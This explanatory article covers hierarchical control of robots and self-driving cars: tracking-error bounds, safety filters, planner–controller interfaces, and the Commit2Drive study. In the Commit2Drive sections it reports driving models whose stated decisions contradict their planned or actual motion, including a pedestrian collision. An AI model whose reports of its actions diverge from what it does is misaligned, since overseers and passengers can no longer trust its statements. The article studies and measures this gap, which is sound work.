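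*Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Niu, Girard and Scarciotti, 2026) extends the method to nonlinear systems. Its general formula contains a factor of 2 that the car example doesn't need. Using the formula for the car would raise the limit from 0.3 to 0.6 metres and leave the planner only 0.2 metres of room, even though the car would drive the same. The method is demanding because the designer has to solve partial differential equations. The paper's worked example is a voltage converter, not a robot.

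### Leaving room for the error

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) computed the limit by treating tracking as a chase. The planner's simple model moves to increase the distance between itself and the real machine, the machine moves to reduce it, and the wind blows in the worst possible direction. A computer solves this game before the robot moves and stores the largest distance that can open up between the model and the machine, along with the best control for each relative position.

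During the flight, software enlarges every obstacle by that distance, and the planner looks for a path between the enlarged obstacles. Any controller may steer the robot while it is well inside the limit, but the stored safety control takes over when the robot reaches it.

The researchers tested this on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. The planner treated it as a point moving at up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction, and the wind added at most 0.1 metres per second. The limit on the tracking error was 0.81 metres in each direction. The planner can therefore use a gap between two walls only if it is wider than 1.62 metres plus the quadrotor's own width. The actual error is usually smaller, because the limit assumes that the planner moves to make the error as large as possible, which a real planner doesn't do.

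The tracking error also limits how fine the commands can usefully be. Matni and colleagues assume a tracking error of at most 0.05 units for their small wheeled robot, so its planned path stays that far from the edge of the area. The top layer plans on a grid of cells about 0.143 units wide. To guarantee that the robot itself stays inside a commanded cell, the path would have to stay in a strip about 0.043 units wide. If the error could reach 0.08 units, no path could guarantee this, and the designer would need larger cells or a better controller.

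For planners that issue velocities, Matni and colleagues describe a *safety filter*, which changes a command as little as possible to keep the robot from approaching an obstacle too fast. At a distance $h$ from the obstacle, the filter allows an approach speed of at most $\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is now a number rather than the function above. With $\alpha$ = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot half a metre away at up to 0.5.

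The real robot doesn't reach the filtered velocity at once. If its velocity error shrinks exponentially at a rate $\lambda$ that is greater than $\alpha$, the robot still avoids the obstacle, provided it starts far enough away:

$$h(0) \ge \frac{M\,\lVert \dot e(0)\rVert}{\lambda - \alpha}$$

where $\dot e$ is the velocity error and $M$ a constant of the controller. With $M$ = 1, $\lambda$ = 5 per second and a starting error of 0.8 metres per second, the robot needs 0.2 metres. With $\lambda$ = 2, it needs 0.8 metres. This gives a precise reason for making the inner loop faster than the layer above it.

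An experiment with the four-legged robot ANYmal suggests that safety limits work better in both layers than in only one. The robot had to place its feet on stepping stones. With limits in both the planner and the fast controller, it missed no stones in 140 steps. It missed five with limits only in the fast controller and six with limits only in the planner.

### What a tracking guarantee leaves out

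The 0.5 metres in the lane example apply to the middle of a car that points straight ahead. If the car is 4.5 metres long and points 3 degrees to one side, its front corner sticks out another 12 centimetres. The limit also covers only the disturbances and errors included in the proof. The 2017 version of FaSTrack handled only stationary obstacles, and *FaSTrack* (2021), a longer version, leaves sensing errors to future work. If the car's estimate of its own position is 20 centimetres off, the planner has to subtract that as well.

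More fundamentally, the guarantee covers how closely the machine follows a command, not whether the command was what anyone wanted. If the planner chooses the oncoming lane, the controller will keep the car within 0.3 metres of its centre. On Air Inter flight 148, the autopilot probably followed a command that the crew did not intend.

### Giving a spoken decision a measurable meaning

A command such as "slow down" has no tracking error until somebody defines one. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, did this for a driving model. Its planner states one of four speed decisions together with a number, and a fixed rule can read the same two things from any three-second trajectory:

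- If the final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, the decision is *stop*, and the number is the distance covered.
- Otherwise, if the car ends up more than 1 metre per second slower, the decision is *slow*.
- If it ends up more than 1 metre per second faster, the decision is *accelerate*.
- In all other cases, the decision is *keep*.

For the last three decisions, the number is the final speed. If a car travels at 4 metres per second and its planned trajectory ends at 2.5, the rule reads "slow to 2.5 metres per second". Steering isn't part of the decision, because the navigation route determines the path.

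The system converts the decision, its number and the current speed into a code for the network that generates the trajectory. The code contains nothing from the language model's internal state. However, the trajectory network also receives a summary of the camera images, so it could still ignore the code.

As in the waypoint experiment, training on recordings alone doesn't stop a planner from ignoring the decision it is given, because each recorded scene has only one decision. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every planner that uses the decision, there is another that ignores it and fits the recordings equally well.

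Their remedy is to train on the decisions that the driver did not make. Software keeps the recorded path but changes the speed along it. From a speed of 4 metres per second, the published formulas give these four versions:

| Decision | Speed after 3 seconds | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 m/s | 3.2 m |
| Slow | 2.5 m/s | 9.4 m |
| Keep | 4 m/s | 12 m |
| Accelerate | 5.5 m/s | 14.6 m |

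The software then replays the recorded movements of other road users and discards any version that would cause a collision. It also discards versions that break certain traffic rules, for example by keeping the same speed towards a nearby red light. Of 422,141 alternatives, 334,315 passed. The average scene had 2.67 permitted decisions, including the driver's own when the rules allowed it.

For each permitted decision $k$, training reduces the loss

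$$L = 3\,\lVert a_k - \bar a_k\rVert_1 + \bigl[\,0.3 - \rho_k(a_k)\,\bigr]_+ + \bigl|\Theta(a_k) - \theta_k\bigr|$$

where $a_k$ is the network's trajectory and $\bar a_k$ the example. The first term makes the two match. In the second, $\rho_k$ measures how far inside the boundaries of decision $k$ the trajectory lies, and the term is zero once the margin reaches 0.3 metres per second. The third compares the number read from the trajectory, $\Theta(a_k)$, with the commanded number, $\theta_k$. Since the images are the same for all the decisions in a scene, the network can fit the examples only by using the decision.

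### How much the training achieved

Zhang and colleagues compared Commit2Drive with MindDrive, the driving model they built it from. In MindDrive, the decision selects one of seven candidate trajectories. They measured how often the stated decision differed from the planned trajectory (the say-do gap) and from the car's actual motion (the say-exec gap).

Across nearly all of the 220 Bench2Drive routes, MindDrive had a say-do gap of 83.5% and a say-exec gap of 69.6%. The researchers measured Commit2Drive on only ten of these routes. SimLingo, another driving model, comments on its driving in sentences.

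| System | Say-do gap | Say-exec gap |
|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% |

The 83.5% figure may overstate MindDrive's inconsistency. Three of the seven decisions MindDrive can make are to maintain a slow, moderate or fast speed, and the researchers counted all three as "keep". A car that pulls away from a junction to reach a moderate speed would count as contradicting "maintain moderate speed". About three quarters of the conflicts combined a decision to maintain speed with a plan to accelerate.

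If the comparison covers only whether the car gives way, by stopping or slowing, MindDrive's gap falls to 19.8% and Commit2Drive's to 0.8%. MindDrive's 19.8% is still poor, because two unrelated outputs with the same mix of decisions would disagree only slightly more often.

Forcing a decision and planning again gives stronger evidence of whether the planner follows the decision. MindDrive's trajectory matched the forced decision in 27 to 30% of cases, and a planner that ignored the decision would match in about 25%. Its trajectories for different decisions ended 0.51 metres apart on average. Commit2Drive's trajectory matched in at least 99% of cases, and its trajectories for different decisions ended 8.38 metres apart.

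The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, before the final stage of reinforcement learning:

| Version | Say-do gap | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.0% | 76.5 |
| Decision passed as a bare index | 15.0% | 75.2 |
| No alternative decisions in training | 25.0% | 73.6 |
| No consistency losses | 8.0% | 75.6 |

Training on alternatives mattered most. Without it, the trajectory followed every forced decision in only 32% of scenes, compared with 99% for the complete system. The say-do gap rose only to 25% because the decision and the trajectory usually agree in ordinary driving, so a designer who measured only that gap would underestimate the problem.

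### Why the car still did something else

Commit2Drive's planned trajectory almost always matched its decision, but the car's actual motion over the following seconds differed from the decision 52.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to replanning. Each decision covers the next three seconds, but the system makes a new one at every step. If it decides to accelerate and half a second later decides to stop, each plan can match its decision, but the car won't have accelerated as first decided.

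Someone reading the log could predict the car's motion better from SimLingo's comments than from Commit2Drive's decisions, although the comments often contradicted SimLingo's own plans. After correction for chance, Commit2Drive's decisions predicted the motion only slightly better than unrelated decisions would have. A fairer test of the low level would compare each decision with the motion only until the next decision replaces it. The result would still not help a passenger who takes "accelerate" as a forecast for the next three seconds.

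The effect on driving quality was modest. Commit2Drive's final driving score was 78.50, compared with a published 78.04 for MindDrive. MindDrive scored only 73.24 when the researchers ran it on their own computer, so the gain, which they describe as small, is either about half a point or about five points. SimLingo scored 85.07, though it trained on a different dataset.

### Following a wrong decision

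One simulated collision shows that planned motion needs to match the stated decision, but that matching isn't enough if the decision itself is wrong. A car driven by MindDrive was turning while a pedestrian crossed the road. In five consecutive logged frames, the stated decision was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, but the planned waypoints had the car accelerating. The car hit the pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last frame.

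A program that compared the decision with the waypoints could have raised an alarm. But a trajectory that followed the decision to maintain speed might also have hit the pedestrian, because that decision was wrong too.

When MindDrive's stated decision conflicted with its trajectory, the trajectory was usually better. The researchers checked these conflicts on recorded drives, where an expert's driving shows what the car should have done. The decision was wrong in 71% of the conflicts and the trajectory in 13%. MindDrive would probably have driven worse if its trajectories had followed its decisions.

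The same risk appears in Commit2Drive's collision rates on recorded scenes:

| Training | Correct decisions | Planner's own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| With alternative decisions | 0.50% | 1.31% |
| Without them | 1.08% | 1.16% |

The network that had learned to follow decisions collided half as often as the other network when the decisions were correct, but slightly more often when they came from the planner. The planner in this test was an earlier version, and the researchers trained the second network only once, so the small difference in the last column means little. The large rise from 0.50 to 1.31% is more informative because it shows that the planner's mistakes affect the driving once the low level follows its commands. A designer should therefore measure how often the planner is right before training the low level to follow it.

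### Overriding the planner

When the low level follows its commands, simple rules can also overrule the planner. Zhang and colleagues added two rules to Commit2Drive without retraining it. One stops or slows the car at a red light, and the other stops it when a collision is close. During a ten-route run, a rule replaced the planner's decision on 7,375 steps, and the planned trajectory complied with the rule on 7,372 of them.

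With the rules, the driving score on the ten routes fell from 53.09 to 51.57, though the researchers were testing whether the car would follow the rules, not whether the rules were good. The rules and the planner rely on the same detection of lights and hazards, so if it misses a pedestrian, neither will stop the car.

An emergency stop therefore needs its own sensor and a direct connection to the brakes or motors. FaSTrack's safety control and the safety filter described by Matni and colleagues act at a lower level than a rule that replaces a decision, so they can also correct a bad trajectory, but they still need to detect the obstacle.

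### Telling the planner what is possible

A planner can avoid impossible commands only if it receives information about the machine. In SayCan, which Google presented in 2022, a language model scored how useful each of the robot's skills would be for the user's request. A second network supplied the information about the machine by estimating each skill's chance of success in the current scene. The robot then ran the skill with the highest product of the two numbers.

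Suppose a user asks the robot to wipe up a spill, but no sponge is in view. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness and 0.1 for success, which multiply to 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. Because the product only ranks the skills, the robot will try something even when every useful skill is likely to fail, unless the designer sets a minimum chance of success.

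Inner Monologue, a follow-up from the same year, also passed the outcome of each step back to the language model as text. Estimating success in advance is harder when the planner writes free text, because the designer can't list every possible command.

A planner can also use the low level's failures to learn what is possible. Cipollone and colleagues' learning algorithm starts with a simplified model that may overestimate the reward for a command. If the low-level controller can't find a way to earn that reward, the algorithm lowers the prediction and plans again. The algorithm can't change how the model divides the world into blocks, so the designer has to fix a poor division.

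Commit2Drive removes some impossible decisions before the planner chooses. For example, the planner can't choose "slow" below 2.1 metres per second, because the car can't lose enough speed without counting as stopped.

If an impossible command gets through anyway, refusing it isn't always safe. Commit2Drive's training examples exclude stops that need braking harder than 4.45 metres per second squared. At that limit, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs at least 15/4.45 = 3.4 seconds to stop, so it can't stop within the three seconds a decision covers. If commanded to do so, the controller should brake as hard as it can and report that it needs about 25 metres, because rejecting the command and keeping its speed would be more dangerous. But a robot arm given a target beyond its reach should usually stay where it is and report the problem.

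When a command fails, the controller should report the reason if it has evidence of one. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The cup's estimated position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the gripper may have closed too late. If the controller reports only that the grasp failed, the planner has no basis for choosing whether to look again, try another grip or close the gripper sooner.

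### Writing the interface down

The designer should write down what each command means before anyone builds or trains the two layers. The entries for two commands might look like this:

| Term | Car: "slow to 2.5" | Robot arm: "move hand to (0.40, 0.10, 0.25)" |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Metres per second | Metres |
| Reference frame | Speed over the ground, along the planned path | Absolute position, measured from the robot's base |
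| Duration | 3 seconds, or until a new command arrives | Arrive within 2 seconds, then hold for up to 5 |
| Feasible range | At least 0.5 m/s, and more than 1 m/s below the present speed | Up to 0.8 m from the shoulder and clear of the table |
| Permitted error | 0.3 m/s at the end of the command | 0.01 m on arrival |
| If the command cannot be met | Brake as far as possible, stay in the lane, report the speed reached | Stop, hold position, report the reason |

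Some entries depend on each other. In the lane example, the controller can keep the error below 0.3 metres only if the planner moves the line sideways at no more than 0.6 metres per second. The specification has to state both numbers, and software should check both while the car drives. Engineers call this an *assume-guarantee contract*, in which the controller guarantees the error limit as long as the assumption about the planner holds. Anyone who later speeds up the planner or softens the controller has to recalculate the limits.

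The specification should state how long each command lasts, including whether a new command replaces the old one immediately or only after the current action chunk ends, and what happens if no new command arrives. Holding the last position is reasonable for an arm above a table, but a car that holds its last speed after its planner fails will eventually collide with something.
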